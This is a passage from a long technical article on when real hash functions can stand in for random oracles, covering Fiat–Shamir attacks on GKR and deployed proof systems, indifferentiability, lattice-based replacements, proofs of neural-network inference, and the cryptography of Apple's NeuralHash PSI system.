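The two outputs always differ, so they can't both be zero. The prover still claims that the output is (0, 0) and uses the digest of C* as the witness. The verifier's challenge is then h(⟨C*⟩, (0, 0), α), which equals γ. The construction isn't circular, because the digest is an input to the circuit and the design of C* doesn't depend on it. As in the diagonal argument of Canetti and colleagues, the attacker gives a function its own description as input.

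Suppose p = 101 and γ = 37. The real output is (37, 36), and its line is 37(1 − X) + 36X = 37 − X. The line for the claimed output (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. At r = 50, the real line is −13, or 88 modulo 101, so the claim that it is 0 there would be false and the prover would almost certainly fail. But the hash always gives r = 37, where both lines are 0. The verifier therefore asks for a proof that the real output's line is 0 at 37, which is true, so the prover can prove it honestly. A live verifier would pick 37 with probability 1/101, or about 2^-128 in a 128-bit field.

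With a random oracle, nobody could build C*, because no circuit computes a random oracle.

The paper's second theorem covers useful circuits, which matters because a false claim about a useless one might not harm anyone. For any circuit C that meets some mild conditions, any input x* and any output y*, an attacker can build a circuit that computes the same function as C and prove that it outputs y* on x*, even when that output is wrong.

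The new circuit computes the real result y = C(x, w) and a number γ, then feeds the values (a, b, c, d) = (γ, γ − 1, y, y*) into the formula (a − b)(c − d) + d. Since a − b is always 1, the result is y. For example, with γ = 37, y = 5 and y* = 9, the formula gives (37 − 36)(5 − 9) + 9 = 5. The cheater pretends that the four values were (0, 0, 5, 9), for which the formula gives 9. The polynomials of the real and pretended values agree at every point whose first coordinate is γ, so γ must equal the first coordinate of the point that the verifier will use. The circuit can compute that coordinate in advance by simulating the protocol on the pretended values, which don't contain γ.

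Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a program that grades homework. An altered version gives every student the right grade, yet a student with wrong answers can prove that it accepted those answers. Testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because tests only show what the program computes, and whether its proofs can be trusted depends on how it is written.

The attack needs a circuit deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. The basic version also requires that the attacker can choose the circuit after the hash function is public. Banning circuits that contain the hash function doesn't prevent the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe a circuit that runs any program it receives as data, so the attacker can pass in the hash function's code as part of the witness. This works even if someone else chose the circuit beforehand, but the circuit must be very deep. They sketch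 a more efficient variant for commitments that can be added together.

### The repair and what it leaves open

The attack grew out of a draft announcement by the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether. In October 2024, the foundation was planning a bounty for attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transform with a popular hash function called Poseidon, and it asked Ron Rothblum to review the draft. According to Quanta Magazine, Rothblum replied that cryptographers had known for decades about contrived protocols that fail with any hash function, and he was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about this work.

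The company Polyhedra offers a version of the vulnerable proof system called Expander. The researchers told the company about the vulnerability shortly before they published, and it quickly released a patch based on a change they had suggested. The change is meant to keep the circuit too weak to compute the hash function. A designer can either use a deeper hash function or make the circuit shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. About a month later, Arnon and Yogev proposed another modification based on the same principle.

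Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on protocols with these countermeasures, but they call it an open question whether such protocols are secure. Some applications can't accept the restriction. In a recursive proof, a prover shows that a verifier accepted an earlier proof, usually to make the result smaller, so the circuit must contain the verifier, including its hash function. Random-oracle proofs don't cover this case, because an oracle has no code to put in a circuit.

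*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the attack beyond GKR. Many modern systems accept a program and convert it into the equations that they then prove. If the first challenge depends only on the program, an attacker who writes the program can prepare the proof before anything ties it to particular equations. Variants of two published proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Deriving the first challenge from the equations instead is a simple change, and Fenzi proved that it stops the attack and makes the system as sound as it would be with equations that no program had generated.

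Other recent results are more reassuring. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) closed a gap in the random-oracle proof for a popular class of systems. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) showed that the transform can be secure in the standard model for some protocols with many rounds. Kalai told Communications of the ACM that she and three colleagues had proved the transform sound for GKR under standard assumptions. This is consistent with the attack because their proof uses a specially built hash function and concerns the original protocol, in which the prover doesn't commit to a witness.

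### Proofs that a neural network produced an output

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model, so several groups are building systems that prove a particular network produced a given output. The GKR protocol suits these proofs well because a neural network computes in layers, mostly by adding and multiplying.

Expander is one of the systems used for this. Polyhedra's zkPyTorch compiler turns ordinary neural networks into circuits for Expander, and Polyhedra reports about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on one CPU core. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes JSTProve, another toolkit that uses Expander.

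Newer systems rely on different protocols but still compute their challenges with a hash function. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one GPU. The system combines sumcheck with a form of GKR for table lookups. Its round-by-round soundness error is 2^-103 in the random oracle model. A cheater who computes 2^60 hashes would therefore succeed with probability at most about 2^-43 if the hash function, BLAKE3, behaves like a random oracle.

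Unlike plain GKR, Sable makes the prover commit to the intermediate values, which removes one of the properties that made the 2025 attack possible. But its proofs are large, about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and Solberg plans to shrink them with recursion. The recursive circuit would have to compute BLAKE3's core step about 4.2 million times, so it would contain the hash function that produces the challenges.

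*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks only a random sample of the network's computation, chosen by a hash. If at least half of the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss the bad part with probability at most 2^-105. A provider might hash repeatedly in search of a lucky sample, and allowing for 2^64 attempts raises the probability to 2^-41, just below the target of 2^-40. The number of samples thus comes directly from a random-oracle bound. Song keeps the hash function that produces the challenges outside the circuit and makes a separate assumption about a second hash function, which the circuit does compute.

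These systems replace more than the hash function. Sable's proofs concern an integer-only version of the network, because floating-point results can change with the hardware and the order of operations. On one collection of text, the integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies only if the provider serves the integer version. Song objects that providers run floating-point models in practice, and instead proves that sampled steps stay within a tolerance. But with the default settings, a provider can skip just under half the work in every response and still pass.

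Some of this work comes with machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which Fenzi co-wrote, introduced a system called FlashProve. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved the protocol sound in the proof checker Lean, but only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that run it. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) is about database updates, not neural networks. It leaves the Fiat–Shamir transform out of its analysis and cites the 2025 attack as a reason for care.

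### When part of the transcript is missing

The transform also fails if the hash leaves out something that the prover can still change. Schnorr's protocol, in which the prover shows knowledge of the secret number x behind a public value Y = g^x, is a simple example. The prover sends A, receives a challenge c and answers with z, and the verifier checks that g^z = A · Y^c. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a forum discussion, compares two ways to compute c. If c = H(g, Y, A), the prover has to settle on Y before learning c. If c = H(A), a cheater can choose A and z at random, compute c, and only then solve the equation for Y:

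Y = (g^z / A)^(1/c).

The proof passes although the cheater doesn't know x. Cryptographers call this version the weak Fiat–Shamir transform.

*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports the same kind of error in six much larger systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Binius64 and Expander. In each, the verifier computed challenges before hashing some of the values in the claim. Once an attacker knows the challenges, the verifier's checks become equations that the attacker can solve. Suppose a check is 3a + 5b = 31, where a is a program's output and b is another value missing from the hash. The honest values are a = 2 and b = 5. An attacker who wants the output to be 7 sets b = 2, and the check still passes. OtterSec used such errors to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

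The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, with one or two lines of code in each. In Expander, the public input was missing from the hash. Polyhedra corrected this in January 2026, about a year after the patch for the GKR attack. This bug was easier to exploit because the attacker didn't need a specially built circuit.

OtterSec gives several reasons why the error recurs. Papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the transform to programmers. In modular software, the programmer of each part may assume that another part hashes a value. Every hash takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip any value that seems safe to omit. Ordinary tests run an honest prover, so they don't expose the error.

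The hash must include all the prover's messages so far, as well as the whole statement. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a verifier written for the blockchain network Linea. The verifier used its last challenge only to combine two checks into one, and computed that challenge without two of the prover's messages. A cheater could compute the challenge first and then solve for two messages that passed the combined check, even for a false statement. Auditors found the flaw in September 2023, before release, and the maintainers published a fix in October.

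Some developers of AI systems now guard against such errors. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype that proves the outputs of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Before each challenge, the prototype hashes the full public statement, including the commitment to the reward model's weights, and everything the prover has sent so far.

### Which failures count against the random oracle model?

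One can tell whether an attack exposes a flaw in the random oracle model by asking whether the attack would still work with a truly random function and whether a different hash function would stop it.

| Cause | Works with a random oracle? | Stopped by another hash function? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part of the transcript | Yes | No | The six systems that OtterSec examined |
| Broken hash function | No | Yes | Collisions in MD5 |
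| Failure of the idealisation | No | Only if the circuit can't compute it | The attack on GKR |

Broken hash functions have done real damage. In 2008, for example, researchers used collisions in MD5 to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. The remedy was to stop using MD5. The random oracle model includes no claim that any particular function is good, so we learn little about the method from such cases. We learn even less when programmers leave parts of the transcript out of the hash, because the random-oracle proof covers a different protocol, one that hashes the whole transcript.

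Most of the failures in deployed proof systems described here are coding errors. *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem*, a 2025 conference talk by Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues, listed the GKR attack among theoretical attacks with practical implications, and faulty implementations of the transform among vulnerabilities found in practice. Justin Thaler, a researcher at Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta Magazine in July 2025 that such bugs were the greater worry in the near term. In September 2025, OtterSec reported one in Jolt, which Andreessen Horowitz had built.

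### The dispute over what the proofs are worth

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result implied and ended their 1998 paper with three separate opinions. Canetti considered the random oracle model a bad abstraction because a proof in it doesn't show that breaking the real scheme requires solving a hard problem. He wanted researchers to identify the specific properties that a protocol needs and build functions that have them. Goldreich accepted the model only as a sanity check. He thought designers should reject a scheme that fails with a random oracle, but that they learn little about a scheme's security when it passes. He also worried that people mistook passing the check for actual security. Halevi thought the method was a useful engineering tool because schemes designed with it had held up in practice, but he was uneasy that theory couldn't explain this success and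 made it look like luck.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the model more firmly in *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective* (2015). They argued that there was no evidence that relying on a random oracle in its proof makes a protocol weaker in practice. They also gave examples in which designers introduced weaknesses by changing protocols to avoid random oracles.

The GKR attack is the kind of evidence they said was missing, though one can reply that it is still contrived. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Green called it real, "albeit wildly contrived". Thaler thought people were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part, since other programs would be more efficient. Canetti answered that programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and that an attacker could slip the malicious part into code too complex to audit. Yogev believed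 that thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

The objection that the attack is contrived seems weaker here than for the older examples. Those required a designer to build a strange protocol, which sensible designers don't do. The GKR attack requires only a strange program, and on some systems the attacker can write the program. Fiat and Shamir meant their transform for identification schemes, where the statement has a fixed form and leaves no room for a program. For signatures of that kind, the good record that Koblitz and Menezes described is still some evidence of security. It is much weaker evidence when strangers can submit programs, because the random-oracle proof doesn't cover an attacker who puts the hash function inside the program.

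Proofs of neural-network inference fall somewhere in between. A customer can insist on a fixed, public architecture, which stops the provider from choosing an arbitrary circuit. But the provider still chooses the weights, and the variant with a general-purpose circuit shows that a malicious program can be supplied as data. It is unclear whether anyone could hide a hash computation in the weights of a practical model and exploit it, but fixing the architecture doesn't rule it out.

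## What has justified replacing the oracle in cryptography?

In 1998, Canetti recommended building hash functions with the specific properties that protocols need. Cryptographers have since done this for some protocols, using hard lattice problems. They have also worked out when a hash function built from small ideal parts can replace a random oracle. Each method covers only certain systems, and most proof systems that companies deploy lack a complete justification.

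### How a perfect part can make a flawed hash function

SHA-256 hashes a long message in pieces. A compression function g takes a 256-bit state and a 512-bit block of the message, and returns a new state. For a message with blocks m₁, …, m_ℓ,

y₀ = a fixed constant, y₁ = g(y₀, m₁), y₂ = g(y₁, m₂), …, H(m) = y_ℓ.

The hash function pads the end of the message with data that includes the message's length. Cryptographers call this design the Merkle–Damgård construction, and MD5 and SHA-1 use it too.

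The hash is the entire final state, so anyone who has it can continue the computation. This explains the weakness in MD5 that Bellare and Rogaway pointed out. Given a tag t = H(k, m) for a message m under a secret key k, an eavesdropper can choose a block z and compute g(t, z), which is the correct tag for the longer message consisting of m, the padding after it, and z. The eavesdropper only needs to know or guess the key's length, so that z can end with the right total length. This attack, called length extension, works however good g is, because the eavesdropper only runs g forwards.

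In *Flickr's API Signature Forgery Vulnerability*, Rizzo (2009) announced that he and Thai Duong could forge signed requests to Flickr without knowing the shared secret. Several other sites described the same signing process. One of them, Vimeo, tried to fix the flaw by requiring a particular parameter to come first, which didn't help because attackers add their data at the end. Developers still make the underlying mistake. According to *Length-extension attacks are still a thing* (2025), many people assume that if nobody can invert a hash function, nobody can compute the hash of a related input either.

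The random-oracle proof for these tags treats the hash function as a single object with no internal structure, but the real function has internal structure that the attack uses. Standard quality tests don't reveal this weakness because the construction preserves collision resistance.

### Indifferentiability

*Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology* (Maurer, Renner and Holenstein, 2003) defined when one system can replace another in this setting. *Merkle-Damgård Revisited* (Coron, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) adapted the definition to hash functions. An attacker can also query the compression function directly, so it isn't enough for the hashes to look random.

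The definition therefore compares two situations. In the real one, a distinguisher D can query both the hash function C^g and the compression function g, where g is itself a random function with short inputs. In the ideal one, D can query a random oracle O and a simulator Sim, an efficient program that imitates g. Sim can query O too, but it doesn't see D's queries to O. The construction C is indifferentiable from a random oracle if there is a simulator for which

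|Pr[D outputs 1 with C^g and g] − Pr[D outputs 1 with O and Sim]|

is negligible for every efficient D. In other words, Sim has to make up a compression function that fits the random oracle.

No simulator can do this for plain Merkle–Damgård hashing. D queries the hash on a random block m₁ and gets u, then queries g(u, m₂) and gets v. It then queries the hash on the two-block message (m₁, m₂) and outputs 1 if the result is v. (This example omits padding.) In the real situation, the result is always v. In the ideal one, Sim receives only u and m₂ but has to return O(m₁, m₂). It can't recover m₁ from u without inverting the random oracle, so it almost always fails. This is a length-extension attack, and any construction that allows one fails the definition.

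Coron and colleagues proved that any one of four small changes is enough. A designer can put the message's length in the first block, drop part of the output, apply an independent function to the final state, or hash the result a second time, much as the HMAC standard for authentication tags does.

A simulator can succeed in a simplified case where the hash of (x, y) is g₂(g₁(x), y) and g₁ and g₂ are independent random functions. Sim answers each query to g₁ with a random string and records it. When D queries g₂(v, y), Sim searches for an x whose recorded answer was v. If it finds one, it returns O(x, y), and otherwise it returns a random string. The simulation fails only if two g₁ values collide or D guesses one without querying g₁. After q queries, the probability of failure is at most 2q²/2^n for n-bit values, or 2^-95 for n = 256 and q = 2^80.

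Dropping output bits works only if enough are dropped. With s bits dropped, the bound for short messages is on the order of q²/2^s for q queries. Truncating SHA-512 to 256 bits gives a bound of about 2^-96 for 2^80 queries. SHA-224 drops only 32 bits of SHA-256's state, so it has no useful bound beyond about 2^16 queries.

### What the composition theorem transfers

If C^g is indifferentiable from a random oracle, then a cryptosystem P that is secure with the oracle is also secure with C^g, as long as g is ideal. To see why, take an attacker A that can query g, and treat P and A together as a distinguisher that outputs 1 when A wins. Replacing C^g and g with O and Sim changes A's chance of winning by at most some negligible ε. Now treat A and Sim as a single attacker A′, which queries only O:

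Pr[A wins against P with C^g] ≤ Pr[A′ wins against P with O] + ε.

The random-oracle proof already bounds the probability on the right. Maurer and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any replacement that is safe in every cryptosystem must be indifferentiable.

The theorem covers how the hash function is built from the compression function, but not the compression function's own code, which is public. The uninstantiable signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues therefore still fails when its hash function is an indifferentiable construction, because the attacker can submit the code of the whole hash function. Designers still benefit because the unproved claim now concerns the compression function, a much smaller object on which they and their critics can concentrate.

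They also have to choose the right object to idealise. Compression functions often come from a block cipher E through the formula g(x, y) = E_y(x) ⊕ x, where the message block y serves as the key. (SHA-256 uses addition instead of exclusive-or.) Such a g is not a random function even if E is ideal. For any y, decrypting a string of zeros under y gives an x with E_y(x) = 0, so g(x, y) = x. With a random function, finding x and y with g(x, y) = x would take about 2^256 attempts. Coron and colleagues therefore proved their four fixes again, starting from an ideal cipher. An ideal cipher is a more accurate starting point, but Black showed that a hash function can be secure with an ideal cipher and insecure with every real one.

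### Why the theorem fails for a storage audit

For several years, cryptographers believed that the composition theorem applied to any cryptosystem. *Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) gave a simple counterexample. A client checks that a server still has her file M by sending it a random challenge C. The server returns H(M, C), and she compares this with her own calculation. If H is a random oracle, a server that has deleted much of the file can't answer.

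Suppose H is the construction that drops half the output, which Coron and colleagues proved indifferentiable. The server can process M up to the point where C would begin, store the state, and delete the file. When a challenge arrives, it continues from the stored state and computes the right answer. With SHA-512 truncated to 256 bits, a server could pass the audit for a gigabyte file by storing 64 bytes, provided the file fills a whole number of blocks.

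The proof of indifferentiability and the composition theorem are both correct, but the theorem covers only single-stage games, in which one attacker keeps its full memory throughout. In the audit, the attacker acts in two stages and may pass only a short state from one to the other. The theorem's proof merges the attacker with the simulator, which has to remember earlier queries. The simulator's memory would then have to pass between the stages too, and it contains the file. The merged attacker therefore exceeds the limit on state, and the random-oracle proof doesn't cover it.

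Hashing the challenge before the file prevents this attack, and SafeStore, the system that inspired the example, used this order. But other security definitions also have several stages, including those for deterministic encryption, where the same message always gives the same ciphertext, and some for password-based cryptography. Ristenpart and colleagues proved that indifferentiability is not enough in these settings either.

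Ristenpart and colleagues also proposed a stronger condition, reset indifferentiability, under which the distinguisher can wipe the simulator's memory at any time. This condition implies a composition theorem for games with multiple stages. But Luykx, Andreeva and colleagues (2012) noted in *Impossibility Results for Indifferentiability with Resets* that no practical way of building a long-input hash function from a short-input one satisfies it. The alternative is to prove each scheme secure with the actual construction, as Ristenpart and colleagues did for several public-key encryption schemes. These direct proofs are harder, and they still assume that part of the construction is ideal.

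### Hashes as symbols

Software that checks security protocols often uses a more drastic idealisation. In a Dolev–Yao model, messages are algebraic expressions and hash(m) is just a symbol. Nobody can work out m from hash(m) directly; they can only guess m and compare the hashes.

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes*, asked whether a real hash function can replace this symbol in every protocol. They used a simulator-based test similar to indifferentiability and found that no real function passes. Suppose a user picks a random message, gives it to the attacker privately, and sends its hash through the system. With a real hash function, the attacker can check that the two match. In the symbolic version, the simulator has to produce a matching string for a message it has never seen. With a random oracle, it can do this by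 picking any string and returning it as the hash when the attacker later queries the message.

The symbolic model is sound with real hash functions under some restrictions, such as when protocols hash only single fresh random numbers. Forbidding users to hash ordinary message content isn't enough by itself, because they can encode the same content in large expressions made of other symbols. The negative result concerns replacement in arbitrary protocols, and Backes and colleagues left open whether the usual model is sound in some weaker sense.

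### Building a function with the required property

Indifferentiability proofs always assume that the hash function's underlying primitive is ideal. Removing that assumption requires identifying which properties a protocol needs from its hash function. No function family is correlation intractable for every evasive relation, but the Fiat–Shamir transform often needs correlation intractability only for a small class of relations.

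Suppose the verifier flips n coins to select which commitments the prover must open. A cheater who has sent the commitments a can answer at most one sequence of flips successfully, called Bad(a). The transform is sound with a hash function h if nobody can find an a with h(a) = Bad(a). If the commitments have a trapdoor, which only the security proof uses, whoever knows it can open them all and compute Bad(a) efficiently. The transform is therefore sound if, for every function f below some fixed size, nobody can find an x with h(x) = f(x).

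The size limit avoids the diagonal counterexample, in which f maps each seed x to f_x(x). Computing this f takes at least as long as computing the hash function, so a designer who knows the limit can exclude it by making the hash function more complex than any f within the limit.

In *Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge and Correlation Intractability from Circular-Secure FHE*, Canetti, Lombardi and Wichs (2018) built such a family from fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In outline, the public seed contains an encrypted dummy program, and the hash of x is the ciphertext produced by running the encrypted program on x.

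Suppose an adversary can find an x with h(x) = f(x). In the proof, we replace the dummy program with one that computes f(x), decrypts it as if it were a ciphertext, and returns the opposite bit. Now h(x) always decrypts to the opposite of what f(x) decrypts to, so h(x) can never equal f(x) and the adversary must fail. But an adversary that succeeds before the swap and fails after it can tell the two encrypted programs apart, which the encryption is supposed to prevent.

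In this argument, the adversary has all the code and the seed. The swapped program contains the secret key, so the argument has to assume that the encryption stays secure even when it encrypts its own key. *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) removed that assumption and assumed only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Solving it efficiently would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

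### Which protocols this covers

Peikert and Shiehian thus obtained non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for every statement in NP, the class of statements with a witness that anyone can check quickly. *Fiat-Shamir* (Canetti, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to the original GKR protocol to obtain short proofs about a broad class of computations without a witness.

Commercial systems usually need both short proofs and a witness that only the prover has. The method has trouble with this combination because a commitment much shorter than the data fits many data sets, each with its own bad challenges, so Bad(a) is no longer a single value. In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved more generally that no black-box reduction can base very short proofs for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption (one that an efficient test could show to be wrong) if the cheater can choose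 the false statement after seeing the seed. Khovratovich and colleagues cite this barrier as a reason why the standard-model results mostly concern computations without a witness.

Micali's construction produces the kind of short proof that Canetti and colleagues used in their signature scheme. With some commitment schemes, it is unsound whatever hash function replaces the oracle. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, partly avoided this problem by using a special commitment that ties the prover to a short digest of the data, with just enough information to determine the verifier's decision. Few challenges would then make the verifier accept a false statement, and a lattice-based hash function can avoid them. Their theorem applies only when the false statement is fixed before the seed is drawn, and such a commitment is so far known only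 under strong assumptions. Even so, the theorem rules out an attack on Micali's construction that works for every choice of components.

These theorems also don't apply to the hash functions used in deployed systems, such as SHA-256, BLAKE3 and Poseidon. Lattice-based hash functions are slow, and Arnon and Yogev note that the provable approaches often lack concrete efficiency. A theorem that some hash function makes a protocol sound is a reason to think the protocol isn't hopeless, but it is not evidence about the deployed function.

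### One assumption for many uses

Designing a function for each protocol is laborious. In 2013, Mihir Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Sriram Keelveedhi proposed a single property meant to serve many protocols. They called a function with this property a universal computational extractor (UCE), and used such functions to replace random oracles in schemes for deterministic encryption and storage audits, among others.

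The definition splits the adversary into a source and a distinguisher. The source queries an oracle, which is either a random oracle or the hash function f_s with a seed s hidden from the source. It then sends a message L to the distinguisher, which also receives s and guesses which oracle the source queried. If L were unrestricted, the source could send a query x and its answer y, and the distinguisher could check whether f_s(x) = y. The definition therefore allows only unpredictable sources, which roughly means that when the oracle is random, nobody can feasibly work out any of the source's queries from L.

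Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach soon found that no function has this property if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such an obfuscator scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. The source queries a random x, gets y, and sends an obfuscated program that takes a seed s and tests whether f_s(x) = y. The distinguisher runs this program on the real seed, and the test passes if the oracle was the hash function.

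The source also counts as unpredictable. Suppose seeds have 256 bits and outputs have 512. If the oracle was random, the probability that some seed passes the test is at most 2^256 · 2^-512 = 2^-256. The program then almost certainly rejects every input, so nobody can distinguish its scrambled version from that of a program that always rejects and doesn't contain x. (If outputs are shorter, the source makes more queries.) As in the signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues, the attack works because a real function has a short description, which here is the seed.

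In 2013 such obfuscators were speculative, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions. By then, Bellare and his colleagues had revised the definition. One revision requires that even a predictor with unlimited computing power can't find the queries. This excludes the attack, because such a predictor could extract x from the scrambled program, but the revised definition supports fewer applications. Another revision limits how the source can compute its message, but Brzuska and colleagues extended their attack to it.

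### Adding a puzzle to Fiat–Shamir

For the hash functions in everyday use, Arnon and Yogev tried to block the known attacks without changing the function. In the GKR attack, a circuit computes its own challenge. Their modified transform, XFS, makes the prover solve a puzzle before it can compute the challenge:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message a to get a puzzle z.
2. It solves the puzzle and gets a solution s.
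3. It hashes the statement, a and s, with some padding in front, to get the challenge.

The verifier can check s quickly, but finding it takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit can compute z but not s. An attacker can't pass s to the circuit as part of the witness either, because a commits the prover to the witness before z exists.

Arnon and Yogev ask the prover to build a large tree of hashes that depends on z. A hash of the root then selects, say, 128 leaves for the prover to reveal. Someone who has computed only half the leaves can answer a given selection with probability about 2^-128. A Bitcoin-style puzzle, in which one looks for an input whose hash starts with many zeros, isn't suitable because a lucky guess can solve it at once.

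The paper proves that XFS is secure for suitable three-message protocols in a model where circuits can contain gates that query the random oracle. A circuit can therefore compute its own challenge, and the ordinary transform fails in this model just as it does in practice. The paper's title refers to white-box security, which would mean security against an adversary who has the hash function's code. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the gates are still black boxes and the model doesn't cover an attacker who studies the code of a real function.

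The theorem doesn't cover GKR either. GKR has many rounds and needs a short description of the circuit, which a circuit with random-oracle gates doesn't have. Arnon and Yogev also name contrived protocols that XFS doesn't protect, including the stronger version of Barak's. Their result is good evidence against one family of attacks, which is how they present it.

### A smaller claim to test

Until recently, every security analysis of Plonk, a widely used proof system, relied on a random oracle. *Plonk Without Random Oracles* (Fuchsbauer and Sefranek, 2026) replaces the oracle with a single assumption, called zero-testing, about the hash function and the commitment scheme. Roughly, it should be infeasible to commit to a nonzero polynomial that is zero at the point obtained by hashing the commitment. The assumption is falsifiable, since anyone who finds such a polynomial can show it.

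They proved from this assumption that a prover who convinces the verifier must know a witness. The proof still idealises the group that Plonk uses, by assuming that an adversary builds every group element it outputs from ones it has received. It no longer idealises the hash function, so an extended version can cover recursive proofs, where the circuit must contain the hash function's code.

Separate evidence supports zero-testing. It holds with a random oracle if the commitments are binding. With the commitment scheme that Plonk normally uses, it also follows from collision resistance in the generic group model. The random oracle still has a role, but only as a reason to believe one precise claim, which cryptanalysts can attack without understanding the rest of Plonk.

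In each successful replacement in this section, someone states the property that the replacement must have, proves the protocol secure using only that property, and gives independent evidence for the property. For the lattice-based functions, the evidence is a reduction to LWE, backed by years of failed attempts to solve it. For an indifferentiable hash function, a theorem supports the construction, but evidence for the compression function has to come from cryptanalysis. The original UCE definition was precise and the proofs from it were sound, but if obfuscation is possible, no function satisfies the definition.

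## What happened when a neural network supplied the hashes for a proven protocol?

In August 2021, Apple proposed a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash turned each photo into a 96-bit hash, which was then used in a cryptographic protocol that came with security proofs. The proofs covered the hash values, not the photos. Within two weeks, someone had built two different images with the same NeuralHash, and a 2026 study found unaltered photos of different people that also had matching hashes.

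### The protocol

Apple wanted to learn which of a user's photos matched a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but only if there were enough matches. Private set intersection (PSI) suits this purpose because it lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly undo the multiplication. G is a fixed public point, and a function H maps every possible image hash to a point.

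1. Apple picks a secret number α and publishes L = αG. For each hash x in the database, it puts the point αH(x) in a table that goes to every phone, and it fills the empty cells with random points.
2. For a photo with hash y, the phone takes the point P from the cell where y would be. It picks random numbers β and γ and computes Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.
3. The phone encrypts information about the photo with a key derived from S, and uploads the result together with Q.
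4. Apple computes αQ and tries to decrypt with the key derived from that point.

If y is in the database, then P = αH(y), so S = αβH(y) + αγG = αQ and Apple has the right key. If the cell holds anything else, S is a random point that has nothing to do with Q, and decryption fails. (In the full protocol, each hash has two possible cells.)

A single match reveals very little, because a second layer of encryption protects the photo's details. The phone hides the key to that layer in a polynomial of degree t, and each match gives Apple one point on it. Apple needs t + 1 points to reconstruct the polynomial, and any fewer reveal nothing about the key. Once an account reaches this threshold, Apple can see a low-resolution version of each matching photo. Phones also upload some fake matches so that Apple can't count the real ones below the threshold.

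### What the proofs guarantee

Bhowmick and colleagues modeled H as a random oracle and assumed that points such as αH(x) look random to anyone who doesn't know α. They proved that a phone's owner learns only the size of the database, even by cheating. They also proved that a cheating Apple learns only what the protocol is meant to reveal, mainly the matches and, above the threshold, the data attached to them.

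Like the proof for RSA signatures, the argument about Apple relies on a simulator that answers queries to the random oracle H. Whenever Apple queries a hash x, the simulator picks a random β, returns βG and stores β. If the table later contains the point βL in a cell for x, the simulator can infer that Apple put x in the database. It can therefore recover the database even if Apple built the table dishonestly. The argument no longer applies once H is ordinary code, because the simulator can't choose the outputs.

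Bellare (2021), in *A Concrete-Security Analysis of the Apple PSI Protocol*, gave a separate proof with explicit numbers for a simpler version without fake matches. Suppose Apple tries to tell apart two photo collections that would give it the same output. Its advantage is at most a few terms for breaking the encryption and the key derivation, plus

4(m + h)/(q − 1),

where m is the number of photos, h the number of oracle queries and q the number of points on the curve. For the curve Apple chose, q is about 2^256, so even if m + h is 2^80 this term is only about 2^-174.

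All these theorems begin with hash values. The protocol's requirement of "no false positives" means that Apple learns nothing about a photo whose hash is missing from the database. Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, calls the chance that the system flags such a hash "crypto-level negligible". That is right about hashes, but if an innocent photo has the same hash as an image in the database, the protocol treats it as a correct match. Bellare moves from hashes to photos in one remark, saying that an honest user who has no CSAM will have zero matches. The theorem allows any number of matches. The remark is true only if innocent photos never share a hash with the database, which neither proof addresses.

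### The premise about photos

It is easy to confuse NeuralHash with the random oracle, because both are hash functions. In Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, a privacy research group counted at least three sets of hash functions in the system. A photo passes through two of them in turn:

photo → NeuralHash → 96-bit value y → H → point on the curve.

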